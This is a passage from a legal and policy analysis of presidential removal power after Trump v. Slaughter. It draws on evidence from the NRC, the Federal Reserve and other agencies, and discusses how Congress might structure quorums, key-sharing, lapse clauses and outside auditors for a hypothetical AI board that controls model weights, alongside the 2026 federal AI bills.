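That month the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026) held another hearing. Crowell testified that commissioners now had to think twice before speaking "for fear of being fired", and that their caution affected the staff. This is the most direct evidence that insecure tenure has changed behavior at the NRC, but it comes from one Democratic commissioner, and Nieh described the staff as enthusiastic and willing to disagree with him.

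Fear of removal did not stop either Democrat from criticizing the executive order's deadlines. In his written *Testimony of Bradley R. Crowell* (2026), Crowell called them "artificial" and complained that the agency had refused reasonable requests for a few more weeks of public comment. Marzano warned that pressure to meet the schedule could lead to mistakes. People outside the commission cannot know what else they might have said if their jobs had been secure.

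The agency had also lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired only 59. Fear is probably only part of the reason. Nieh mentioned long commutes and employers that offer full-time remote work, and a growing nuclear industry can pay experienced regulators more. But inexperienced staff make it harder for any commissioner, protected or not, to challenge an application.

### What the commission has decided

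The NRC's decisions since 2025 have mostly matched what the President wanted. It finished reviewing a construction permit for the reactor developer TerraPower in less than 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule. It also decided to phase out its role in the mock attacks that test security at nuclear plants and let the plants' operators run them. Senator Ed Markey, who wrote the 2005 law on these tests, said the change violated it. Marzano had raised the same legal concern when he voted, though he thought the commission might manage the conflict of interest.

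Three days after *Slaughter*, Rowe (2026) reported in *Nuclear regulators remove requirement to keep radiation as low as possible* that the NRC had proposed to drop a long-standing rule requiring operators to keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", even below the legal limits. The commission said the public would still be adequately protected. In September it proposed a wider overhaul of its licensing and oversight rules, which Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes as another step in carrying out the executive order.

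In October the commission completed a rule that lets commercial license applicants reuse data from reactors that the Energy or Defense Department had authorized (Wilkinson, 2026, *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*). The "rubber-stamp" remark was about the same reactors. Reusing test results can be sensible, though, and Nieh had told senators that every applicant would still have to show that its reactor met the NRC's requirements.

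It is hard to say how much Hanson's dismissal contributed to any of this. Congress had already told the NRC to work faster in a bipartisan 2024 law, and Crowell himself praised the agency's more "enabling" approach. The executive order, the loss of staff and the new appointees all pushed the agency in the same direction. None of the evidence shows a commissioner approving a reactor that he believed was unsafe.

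Outsiders would also struggle to detect such a vote. Executive Order 14215 requires the NRC to send its significant rules to the White House before publishing them. Nieh confirmed in May that the commissioners do not vote publicly before sending a rule or after the White House returns it. He said White House comments had left the technical content largely intact, but without a public record of the votes, outsiders cannot check whether a commissioner gave way. He promised to give the committee a list of the votes.

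An AI licensing board would have the same problem. If its members quietly weakened a testing standard after a call from the White House, the published standard would look like their own judgment.

### Political pressure on the Federal Reserve

Reactor accidents are so rare that a nuclear regulator could become less careful for years without any visible effect. Interest rate policy is easier to study. A President may want low rates before an election because they can raise employment quickly, while the inflation they cause often comes later.

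In *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024), the economist Thomas Drechsel used Presidents' daily schedules and other archival records to count more than 800 meetings and calls between Presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016. President Nixon had 160 of these, while President Clinton, who served longer, had six.

A President may contact the Fed's chairman for reasons other than pressure, such as a banking crisis, so Drechsel relied on a case where the motive is well documented. In 1971 Nixon pushed the chairman, Arthur Burns, to lower interest rates before the 1972 election, and White House recordings captured some of their conversations. Drechsel built a statistical model in which the number of contacts, interest rates, prices and economic output can all affect one another over time. He kept only the versions of the model in which political pressure explained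 the jump in contacts in late 1971, and used them to estimate the general effects of such pressure.

Thomas Drechsel estimated that six months of political pressure on the Federal Reserve, half as strong as Nixon's, eventually raises the price level by roughly 8 percent without a lasting gain in output. Pressure also raised expected inflation more than an ordinary interest rate cut did.

The exact number is uncertain because the method depends heavily on 1971. That August, Nixon also stopped exchanging dollars for gold and froze wages and prices, and a statistical model cannot fully separate the effects of those policies from the effects of his pressure on Burns. The count of private contacts also leaves out public attacks, such as Trump's social media posts about the Fed.

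Even if the estimate is right, Drechsel's study does not show that removal protection works, though it is better evidence that political pressure does harm. The Fed's governors had that protection throughout the Nixon years, yet Burns gave Nixon much of what he wanted. The law was the same under Clinton, so the difference between 160 contacts and six came from how each President chose to behave.

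Comparisons between countries can test the law more directly. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti scored the central bank laws of up to 72 countries from 1950 to 1989. Their index combined 16 legal features, including the length of the governor's term, the rules for dismissal and the limits on lending to the government. They also measured how often the governor changed in practice.

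Industrial countries whose laws gave central banks more independence had lower inflation. In developing countries, legal independence made no clear difference, but frequent changes of central bank governor were associated with high inflation. Argentina's governor had a legal term of four years, but by tradition resigned whenever the government changed, and sometimes when only the finance minister changed. Governors there lasted about a year on average.

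These are correlations, and causation may partly run the other way. Voters who hate inflation may demand both an independent central bank and low inflation, and a government may fire its central banker because prices are already out of control. Still, the study suggests that a removal clause helps mainly where governments usually obey such clauses.

### Independence as custom

The SEC, which regulates financial markets, is the usual American example of independence without a removal clause. Congress created it in 1934, when *Myers* was the leading case and many lawyers doubted that such a clause would be valid. The statute gives commissioners five-year terms and does not mention removal. For decades Presidents, courts and the commissioners acted as if commissioners were protected from removal. Adrian Vermeule's *Conventions of Agency Independence* (2013) argues that a removal clause is neither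 necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice.

Custom can also protect officials whom the President clearly has the power to fire. MacCarthy (2026) gives the example of the Food and Drug Administration in *The Supreme Court's Decision in Trump v. Slaughter is Misguided*. The President can fire the agency's head at will, but Presidents have traditionally left decisions about individual drugs to its scientists. *Slaughter* did not change the agency's legal position.

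These examples show that a written removal clause is not always needed, but Presidents may have followed the SEC's custom partly because of the law. After *Humphrey's Executor* and *Wiener*, a President who fired an SEC commissioner would have expected to lose in court, because *Wiener* had protected an official whose statute was also silent on removal.

In 2025 neither custom nor statute stopped Trump from dismissing members of independent agencies. He dismissed Ellen Weintraub from the Federal Election Commission, whose statute does not mention removal, and Alvin Brown from the National Transportation Safety Board, whose statute limits removal. Greenbaum, Carroll and colleagues, in *Brief of Independent Agency Board Members and Scholars as Amici Curiae*, report that Brown learned of his dismissal in a one-sentence email that gave no reason. The brief was filed on behalf of Brown and others,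 so it is not a neutral source, but the administration did not generally claim to have cause for these dismissals.

Brown's case is a bad sign for the example board's power to test models and report on them. The transportation board has little power over companies, but that did not protect him. It investigates accidents and recommends ways to prevent them, but it does not license or fine airlines.

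The custom had lasted ninety years, but within a year of a President abandoning it, some officials openly rejected it too. In December 2025 Brendan Carr, the chairman of the FCC, told senators that his agency was not independent, because its statute does not protect commissioners from removal. The same day, the agency removed the word "independent" from its description of itself on its website.

A new AI board would have no customs of its own, and its members could not count on a President to respect a custom he had already ignored at older agencies. Congress could write that custom into the board's statute, but this would be the same kind of removal clause that *Slaughter* struck down.

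### How much the dismissals changed

MacCarthy accepts that *Slaughter* was a mistake but expects it to change little. A President could already control an agency's priorities by appointing members as seats came open and choosing the chair. Under President Reagan, the FCC stopped requiring broadcasters to cover public issues fairly. It imposed net neutrality rules on internet providers under President Obama and repealed them under President Trump. MacCarthy sees such swings as a normal result of elections.

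Jamison (2026), in *Why Trump v. Slaughter won't scare off AI investment*, makes a similar argument about business. He thinks regulation has been stable because Congress writes the statutes, agencies need time to change their rules, and courts review the changes. Removal protection was only one part of that system. Freedman goes further, calling the independence of protected commissioners "partly an illusion" on the view that Presidents could always sway them.

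The FCC's history supports them on broad policy. Burns's conduct also supports Freedman, because Burns gave way to a President who could not legally fire him over interest rates. But their argument is weaker where members appointed by an earlier President still hold a majority. At the Consumer Product Safety Commission, Democrats held three of the five seats in May 2025, so choosing a Republican chair had not given Trump control. Trump fired all three Democrats. They said afterward that they had recently voted for a proposed safety standard for lithium-ion batteries and had resisted taking on staff from the Department of Government Efficiency. Without the dismissals, Trump would have had to wait for a seat to open before Republicans could win a contested vote.

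Protection also matters for individual decisions, and MacCarthy concedes more on this point. He writes that the President can now remove a commissioner who is likely to vote the "wrong" way, though firing too many could leave an agency without enough members to act. In August 2025 Trump fired Robert Primus from the Surface Transportation Board, which must approve railroad mergers. A month earlier, Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern had announced the largest merger in the industry's history, and Primus had cast the only vote against the previous large one. The White House said Primus did not fit the President's agenda. It did not mention the merger, so the timing suggests a motive but does not prove it.

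MacCarthy still recommends a bipartisan commission to regulate digital companies, even if the President can fire all its members. A majority would still have to agree on each decision, and removing members would take at least some effort. Events at the NRC give his view some support, since Marzano and Crowell continued to criticize the agency's plans in public after Hanson's dismissal.

MacCarthy may well be right that removal protection would make only a modest difference to the example board's licensing standards, since a new President would gradually get different standards by appointing members and, if the statute allowed it, choosing a chair. Protection would matter more for the vote on the weights, because the President wants a particular answer from the seven current members before the operation begins. He could dismiss the five who refused that same afternoon unless they had valid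 protection, in which case he would have to persuade two of them or wait years for their terms to end.

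## Limits Congress can place on a board whose members can be fired

After *Slaughter*, Congress would be wise to design the example board as if the President could dismiss all seven members at will. It can still decide how he replaces them, how many members must agree before the board acts, and what happens to the weights when the board cannot act. The Congressional Research Service lists several such rules among Congress's remaining options. Some would delay a determined President by weeks or months and force him to act in public, though none would stop him forever.

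### Replacing the members

The Supreme Court did not change the Senate's role in appointments. According to the official summary of *Slaughter*, Congress may not "saddle" the President "with those with whom he cannot work", but the Senate may refuse to confirm the people he would prefer. The President could therefore fire five members at once and then wait months for the Senate to confirm replacements, particularly if the other party controls it.

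He has several ways around this. A Senate led by his own party may approve his nominees quickly. In December 2025 it confirmed two members of the NLRB, the labor board, in one vote that also covered dozens of other nominees. The Constitution also lets a President fill vacancies temporarily while the Senate is in recess. In *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a recess of less than ten days is normally too short for this. The Senate can avoid longer recesses by holding brief sessions without doing business, but a Senate that supports the President could choose to take a longer recess.

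Congress may require Senate consent for inferior officers too, including the manager of the computing site. That would slow a permanent replacement, but the statute would also have to stop the President from installing an acting manager.

### Quorums and voting rules

Senate consent matters little if the President can win votes with the remaining members. At the FTC, a majority of the commissioners in office is a quorum, the minimum number who must take part for a vote to count. If the example board had the same rule, the President could fire four of his five opponents and win the next vote two to one.

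Congress could instead require a quorum of five. Suppose the President fires three opponents, leaving two members on each side. The board cannot act until the Senate confirms a fifth member, who would give the President's side a three-to-two majority. If he also fires the other two opponents, his two supporters still cannot act because they lack a quorum.

Requiring a fixed number of votes is a bigger obstacle. The table shows how many new members the Senate would have to confirm before the President could get the weights. It assumes that every member attends and nobody changes their mind.

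| Rule for releasing the weights | New members needed |
|---|---|
| Majority of the members still in office | 0 |
| Quorum of five, then a majority of those voting | 1 |
| Four votes in favor | 2 |
| Five votes in favor | 3 |
| Seven votes in favor | 5 |

The statute has to set the number of votes needed as a fixed number. If it required two thirds of the members in office, a President with two supporters on the board could fire everyone else, and those two would meet the requirement by themselves.

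A five-vote rule also lets any three members block a decision, which would be dangerous if the decision were to halt a training run that had gone wrong. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules may leave an agency unable to act quickly, or at all. Congress could require five votes to release the weights but only two or three to pause training.

Party balance makes a supermajority harder to assemble. If no more than four members could belong to one party, a decision that needs five votes would need someone from outside the President's party. The Federal Election Commission has a similar design, with six seats, at most three members from each party, and four votes needed for most actions. But a limit on one party's seats doesn't require the President to fill the others, and he can nominate independents or members of the other party who agree with him. He might also argue that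 a party requirement leaves him with people he cannot work with. The Court did not decide that question in *Slaughter*. It held only that party balance cannot save removal protection.

### When the board cannot act

The loss of a quorum can be a safeguard if it is safe for the board to do nothing. If the statute bars anyone from copying the weights without a board vote, and the President removes the quorum by firing three members, no one can legally copy the weights, though the ban might not be followed in practice.

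The same dismissals could be harmful if the project continues without the board. The NLRB lost its quorum in January 2025, when Trump fired Gwynne Wilcox, and lacked one for most of that year. Its regional offices kept holding union elections and investigating complaints, while appeals piled up. That was probably better for workers than closing the offices. In an AGI project, a similar arrangement would leave the site manager training a more capable model while nobody had the authority to stop him.

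If developers cannot release a model without a license, firing three members of the licensing board would stop every new release, and Congress would soon face pressure to abolish the requirement. If developers may go ahead when the board does not answer in time, a President could end regulation by firing the same three people. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposed framework for this second weakness. Developers would have to submit models to CAISI for evaluation but could release them if CAISI missed its deadline, so a staff shortage at the center could let models be released before they are fully evaluated.

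Congress would therefore have to choose a default for each of the board's powers when the board lacks a quorum. Training might stop at the next saved copy of the model, while the weights would stay where they are, guards and security engineers would keep working, and the testers would continue to report.

Congress would also have to limit the board's power to delegate. In late 2007 the NLRB expected to fall to two members, so it delegated its powers to a group of three, two of whom then decided almost 600 cases. The Supreme Court ruled in *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010) that the two had lacked the authority, but the ruling came more than two years after the delegation. If the example board's members had let the manager approve routine copies, a President who fired them might claim that the manager could still do so.

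### Reasons and judges

Congress can require an agency to explain its decisions even when the President can fire its leaders. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency must usually publish a proposed rule, consider comments and give reasons, and a court can set aside a decision if the reasons are inadequate. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules of this kind.

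Limits set by Congress can work even against officials who have no job protection. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because the Commerce Secretary's stated reason appeared contrived, and the census went ahead without it. The President could have fired the Secretary at any time, but doing so would not have produced a better reason for adding the question.

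Procedural requirements would protect licensing decisions better than they would protect model weights. The Administrative Procedure Act's rulemaking requirements do not cover military functions, and the Act does not apply to the President, so he might try to sign an order about the weights himself. He could also classify the reasons for it, which would leave a judge to read them in private.

Congress could go further and require a judge's approval before an order takes effect. Since 1978 the government has needed a warrant from a special secret court for much of its electronic surveillance inside the United States. A similar court could rule on any request to use the project's models against people in the country, such as the order to break into the opposing party's computers. The judge would have life tenure, so the President could not fire her.

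A president could still bypass the judge. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, President George W. Bush authorized some surveillance without the approval of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court and claimed that power as commander in chief. The public learned of it four years later. Court approval therefore works only if the people who hold a model's weights insist on seeing the judge's signature. Judges are also a poor choice for deciding whether a model is safe to train, because the Constitution confines federal courts to legal disputes.

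### Money, reports and expiry dates

Congress could use appropriations to constrain the project, funding it one year at a time and forbidding it to spend anything on transferring weights without a recorded board vote. An official who knowingly violates such a ban can face criminal charges, although prosecutions are almost unknown and the prosecutors answer to the President. A spending condition would constrain training more than copying weights, because training takes enormous sums and copying a file costs almost nothing.

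Reporting requirements are easier to impose, though also easier to ignore. Congress could require the board to notify it before any transfer, and the President to notify it before any dismissal. Both a spending condition and a reporting duty failed in a 2014 prisoner exchange. President Barack Obama sent five detainees from Guantánamo Bay to Qatar in return for a captured American soldier, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. Congress's auditors concluded that the Defense Department had also spent money illegally, but nobody was punished and the detainees were not returned.

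Requiring notice of dismissals has worked no better. A statute requires the President to tell Congress 30 days before removing an inspector general, an official who looks for waste and abuse inside an agency. In January 2025 Trump fired more than a dozen of them without notice. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone, partly because Trump could give notice and fire them again. Even 30 days' notice could still matter for the example board, because Congress might use the time to cut off money or question the members in public.

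Expiry dates address the problem Gorsuch raised in *Slaughter*, that a President can veto any attempt by Congress to take power back. If the board's authority expired every two years, the President would need both houses to renew it, and a majority in either could demand changes first. Most of the Defense Production Act already expires unless Congress renews it. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a related limit in a 2025 bill, which would let a new definition of the AI systems it covers take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

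Model weights will still exist after the statute expires, so a President might let the board's authority end and keep the computers running under some other law. Congress would need to say in advance who guards the weights after that, whether anyone may use them, and when someone must destroy them.

### What happens to the powers if the protection falls

Congress might still give the members for-cause protection, hoping to persuade the Supreme Court to extend the Fed's exception to them, but it would have to plan for losing. Courts usually strike out only the invalid clause of a statute (the doctrine of severability), as the Court did with the CFPB, so the board would probably keep its powers but come under the President's control.

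A lapse clause could do the opposite by ending the board's authority to train models and release weights if a court held that its members were removable at will. Congress would have created such a powerful board on the condition that its members be independent, and the clause would hold later Presidents to that condition. Justice Kavanaugh wrote in a 2020 case that courts should follow such clauses except in extraordinary circumstances.

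*Bowsher v. Synar* is a close precedent. The case concerned budget cuts calculated by the Comptroller General, whom Congress could remove. Because Congress foresaw a challenge, it wrote a fallback under which the cuts would need a joint resolution if the courts rejected his role. The Supreme Court rejected his role and put the fallback into effect, rather than rewriting the rules on removing him so that he could keep calculating the cuts.

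A lapse clause rewards people who want the board to fail. A developer that resented licensing could challenge the members' tenure and, by winning, end licensing altogether. A President who opposed regulation could get the same result by firing one member and declining to defend the statute in court. Congress could reduce this risk by leaving licensing and testing out of the clause. Those powers would then survive under the President's control, which is bad if he abuses them but may be better than no regulation.

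Timing is also a problem. A clause that takes effect only after a final judgment could leave the President in control of the weights for more than a year. One that takes effect as soon as he fires a member would avoid that delay, but he would call it a penalty for using a constitutional power. Defenders of the clause could reply that Congress never had to create the project. Nobody knows which argument would win. A milder version might be legally safer, such as a 60-day freeze on all transfers after any change in the board's membership, whether by dismissal, resignation or death.

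A lapse clause should end the power to use or copy the weights but keep the duty to guard them. Whatever triggers the clause, the manager will still hold the weights. If all authority over them ended, the manager would have no lawful instructions for handling what may be the most valuable file in the country.

### Requiring several people to agree

The board's vote is a legal barrier that the manager could ignore. Congress could add a physical barrier by requiring several people to take part in training, releasing or copying a model. The American military has such a rule for nuclear weapons, which no one may handle alone.

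Cryptography can apply the same idea to model weights. In 1979 Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret key into shares. For the example board, the method would hide the key in a curve that any five of its points determine, and give each member one point. Any five members could combine their points to recover the key, but four could not, because infinitely many curves pass through four points and the method is designed so that four shares reveal nothing about the key. If the board stored the weights in encrypted form, a President who fired five members would not get the weights from the remaining two.

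The President could order the dismissed members to hand over their shares, which would be government property, and prosecute them if they refused. If three shares were lost, nobody could recover the key, so the board would need a backup, and whoever kept it would become the next target. The project also has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and engineers might copy them then unless the chips kept the data encrypted.

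The approvers should not all depend on the same person for their jobs. If the rule required signatures from two Cabinet secretaries and the site manager, the President could replace each of them until he found three who would sign. Requiring several signatures would still have some value. In October 1973 the Attorney General and his deputy both refused President Nixon's order to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. A third official carried out the order that evening, but within days the House was considering impeachment.

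Members of Congress cannot be among the approvers. In 1991 the Supreme Court struck down a board of nine members of Congress that could veto decisions at Washington's airports. The Court reasoned that members of Congress could not exercise the board's power if it was executive, and that Congress had to pass a law if it was legislative.

Military use raises the most serious objection. The two-person rule for nuclear weapons restrains the crews who handle them but gives nobody a veto over the President, who alone can order their use. A law that let an official deny the commander in chief an AI model during a war would very likely fail for the same reasons that the board's power over military use does.

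Congress has better arguments when it writes general rules than when it lets someone else decide each case. It could forbid the project to build a model without certain safeguards, or ban whole categories of use, such as operations against American political parties. For lawful military operations, it could require a written order, signed by the President and confirmed by two officers before anyone copied the weights, with a report to Congress. The law on covert action already requires the President to approve each operation in writing. Such a rule would prevent an aide from starting an operation with a phone call and would leave a record of the President's approval, but it would not stop the reckless operation that the five members opposed.

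Requiring several officials to approve a decision is easier to defend for training than for the battlefield. Congress could, for example, require five board members and the chief safety engineer to approve retraining a model so that it no longer refuses illegal orders. Once the armed forces depend on the model, a President would probably argue that this requirement also interferes with his command.

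### The federal AI bills of 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three major frontier AI bills before Congress in early December 2026. All three would place a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. A draft that Anthropic circulated also relies on Commerce, and a bill to ban superintelligence would create a separate department. None of these proposals has become law.

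| Proposal | Regulator | How the government could stop a model | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | New office in Commerce | Commerce steps in at imminent catastrophic risk (July text) | Introduced in July, since revised |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in Commerce | No release without approval | Announced December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | New regulator in Commerce | The Commerce Secretary blocks its release | Discussion draft |
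| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Permanent statutory ban | Unveiled in September |
| Anthropic draft | Commerce | A federal court grants Commerce's request | Under revision by the company |

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most explicit about who would be in charge. The Commerce Secretary would appoint an Under Secretary for AI Security. The definition that creates the post sets no term and no limits on dismissal, so by default the Secretary could dismiss the Under Secretary, and the President could dismiss the Secretary. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Senate confirms every other under secretary in the department. The omission of Senate confirmation may be accidental, because an earlier draft gave the same work to CAISI's director, whom the Secretary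 appoints.

The new official would make the rules, receive reports of safety incidents and license the private organizations that assess developers, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Commerce would intervene directly against a model only if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, as the Foundation for American Innovation explains in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*.

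The main restraints on this Under Secretary are procedural. Every regulation would have to go through public notice and comment. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds that determine which developers the law covers, but could not lower them to catch a disfavored company. To revoke an assessor's license, the Under Secretary would have to make one of several listed findings, for example that the assessor's plan was misleading. Some of these findings, such as that new technology has made the assessor's methods obsolete, leave more room for pressure from superiors.

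LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows that the July bill had sponsors from both parties and went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised it. Her new version has no binding federal safety standards, and Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the original, has not formally joined it.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, whose announcement Targeted News Service carried on December 3, would go further by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current practice. A statute could at least add published standards. But because the regulator would be inside the Commerce Department, the President would ultimately hold the leverage that comes with licensing.

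Of the three, only the SAFE AI Act currently has a Republican backer. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) presented an outline on November 19, and a discussion draft followed in December. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research.

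These are the broadest powers in any of the three bills, and officials the President controls would hold all of them. Their timing is also a problem, because the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt models almost immediately, while most of the other measures would wait 18 months. A Secretary could therefore stop a company's model before most of the Act's standards applied to anyone, much as Lutnick did to Anthropic in June without this law. The draft also makes developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This liability depends less on the President, because a judge would decide the claims.

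*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would make its ban permanent and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. The President would choose the department's head with the Senate's consent and could dismiss that person at will. A statutory ban leaves officials less discretion than a licensing standard because they cannot grant exceptions that Congress has not allowed, but the President could still decline to enforce the ban.

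Anthropic's draft bill would have judges decide whether to block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that Commerce would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department. The court would also have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

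Anthropic has an interest in making its models hard to block, and Hashim reads the draft as the company's attempt to protect itself from a capricious executive branch. The company's experience is still a good argument for involving a judge. The SAFE draft would work faster against a dangerous model but would be easier for a President to misuse. A compromise might let Commerce halt a model for a few days and require a judge to weigh the harm on both sides before approving a longer halt. After *Politico* published Anthropic's draft in October, the company said that the part overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would revise it.

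Bills that Congress has not passed will expire when its term ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. In July the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) published a bill to establish an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board. But the main proposals deal with private developers, and the July FRONTIER text excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. A national AGI project acting lawfully would fall largely outside that definition, even if its models were very dangerous.

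## Oversight bodies outside the executive branch

The main AI bills of 2026 would put their regulator in a department the President controls. Congress could instead give some of the example board's powers to people who do not work for him. The table compares five ways of doing this.

| Body | Powers it could hold | Who can dismiss its leaders | How a President could get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
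| Office serving Congress | Testing and reporting | Members of Congress | Classify the evidence or keep testers out of the computing site |
| Accredited private auditors | Testing, and advice on licenses | Their own boards | Withdraw their accreditation |
| State regulators | Licensing and testing of private developers | Voters or state officials | Persuade Congress to override state law |
| Corporation chartered by Congress | Training models and holding weights | The President, if the government controls it | Dismiss directors or cut funding |
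| International body | Training, holding weights and deciding who uses them | Member governments | Withdraw, or seize computers on US soil |

In general, the more independent a body is of the President, the less power it has to compel anyone to act. States, for example, can coerce companies but not the federal government. An international body might have both independence and coercive power, but only if its computers were abroad.

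### An office that reports to Congress

Congressional leaders chose four of the six voting members of the Federal Election Commission when Congress set it up in the 1970s. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a commission chosen this way could not write binding rules or sue on behalf of the government. It could still gather and publish information, since a congressional committee may do the same. Roberts cited this distinction in *Slaughter*, but according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Expands Presidential Control Over Independent Agencies* (2026), the space left for such bodies "appears narrow" after the Court's broad reasoning.

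Congress once had an office of this kind, the Office of Technology Assessment. It worked for a board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, and the board chose its director. In reports published in the 1980s, the office expressed doubt that President Reagan's planned missile shield would work. Reagan could not fire anyone there for that, although the Defense Department kept parts of one report classified. In 1995 a new Republican majority in Congress closed the office by ending its funding.

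The head of an AI testing office could be protected from removal by the President and still be accountable to someone else. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch Agency Appointments* (2024), a 2023 law lets a commission of 12 members of Congress appoint and remove, by majority vote, the Architect of the Capitol, who looks after Congress's buildings. Until then, the President had that power. President Biden had fired the previous Architect at Congress's request, according to First Branch Forecast's *Big Changes for the Library of Congress and Government Publishing Office*.

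*Bowsher v. Synar*, a case about budget cuts, limits what an office answerable to Congress can do. The Comptroller General serves a 15-year term. Short of impeachment, Congress can remove him only for listed reasons, such as neglect of duty, and only by a joint resolution, which the President may veto. The Court still considered him too dependent on Congress to execute the laws. If 12 members of Congress could dismiss the head of an AI testing office, that official could not license models or order a developer to stop training.

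A dispute over the Copyright Office shows the danger of combining advice to Congress with regulatory and judicial work. The office advises Congress, but it also writes some binding rules and runs a small-claims tribunal. It is part of the Library of Congress. The President appoints the Librarian with the Senate's consent, and the Librarian appoints the Register of Copyrights, who heads the office, according to Roll Call's *Appeals court halts firing of Copyright Office head Shira Perlmutter* (2025). President Trump fired the Librarian, Carla Hayden, on May 8, 2025. The next day, the office released a report that questioned whether AI companies could always train models on copyrighted works without permission. Trump fired the Register, Shira Perlmutter, on May 10.

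Perlmutter remains in her post under a court order that the Supreme Court left in place. IPWatchdog expects *Slaughter* to shape the final outcome (*SCOTUS Scraps Trump's Bid to Oust Perlmutter for Now*, 2026). The administration has since asked the D.C. Circuit again to let it remove her, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*.

The law professor Blake Reid thinks *Slaughter* hurts Perlmutter's case, because the Court called both rulemaking and in-house adjudication executive. *Slaughter, Cook, and Perlmutter* (Reid, 2026) describes an exchange at the *Slaughter* argument about whether a court should strike out such an office's executive functions or the President's power to remove the official who performs them. The second option would put a new limit on *Slaughter*. Reid adds that Perlmutter's job was never secure, because no statute limits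 the President's power to fire the Librarian, and a new Senate-confirmed Librarian could lawfully replace her on the first day.

A bill the House passed in June 2026 would separate the two roles, with congressional leaders choosing the Librarian and the President choosing the Register, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Passes Bill to Move Copyright Office to Executive Branch* (2026). Another bill would give the Librarian a ten-year term and let three fifths of the members of both chambers end it early. An AI statute would need roughly the same division as the House bill, with advice under Congress and binding decisions under the President.

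Congress could therefore keep the example board's testing power for itself, but its testers could not stop the two remaining members from releasing the weights. They could only tell Congress about it, and a President could make even that difficult by classifying their findings or refusing to let them into the computing site. Suing for access might not help. In 2002 a judge dismissed the Comptroller General's lawsuit for the records of an energy task force led by Vice President Dick Cheney, ruling that the Comptroller General had no standing to sue. If a private developer turned the testers away, a congressional committee could issue a subpoena, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute people who defy one.

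### Private auditors

Freedman proposes separating the measurement of AI risks from decisions about what to do about them. Competing private testers, which he calls independent verification organizations, would assess models against standards set by Congress or by regulation. They would report to CAISI and lose their accreditation if they were no longer independent. Officials would still decide when to fine a developer or halt a model. Freedman argues that states, Congress and the public could all use the same findings, so no administration could suppress an inconvenient one.

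His plan depends too much on CAISI. The administration reportedly told that office to stop publishing its reports on leading models, and could do the same with reports from private testers. The testers would need a legal duty to publish their findings themselves.

Wilf-Townsend is more cautious. He does not think private regulators could or should be fully independent, so he would keep a federal agency above them and leave national security reviews to the government. He aims to make political interference less frequent. Political officials can give an agency head new instructions every day, but they would deal with an auditor on a long license mainly when the license came up for review. The law could also require a formal process before anyone ended the contract early.

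Companies can capture their auditors. Wilf-Townsend mentions the credit rating agencies, whose mistakes contributed to the 2008 financial crisis, and a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat that offers some of the best evidence on how to prevent capture. Gujarat required many factories to have a private firm measure their pollution every year, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative at 473 factories over two years and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

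The researchers picked about half the factories at random for the new system. They assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technicians returned to some factories to repeat the measurements. In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the standard. The factories they audited cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average.

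The Gujarat trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show precisely how much each one helped. AI would also be harder to audit than factory pollution. A technician can measure smoke twice and compare the numbers, but two competent testers may disagree about whether a model is likely to deceive its users. And honest reports probably reduced pollution because a state regulator could punish the factories, so a truthful auditor may change nothing if no one has that power.

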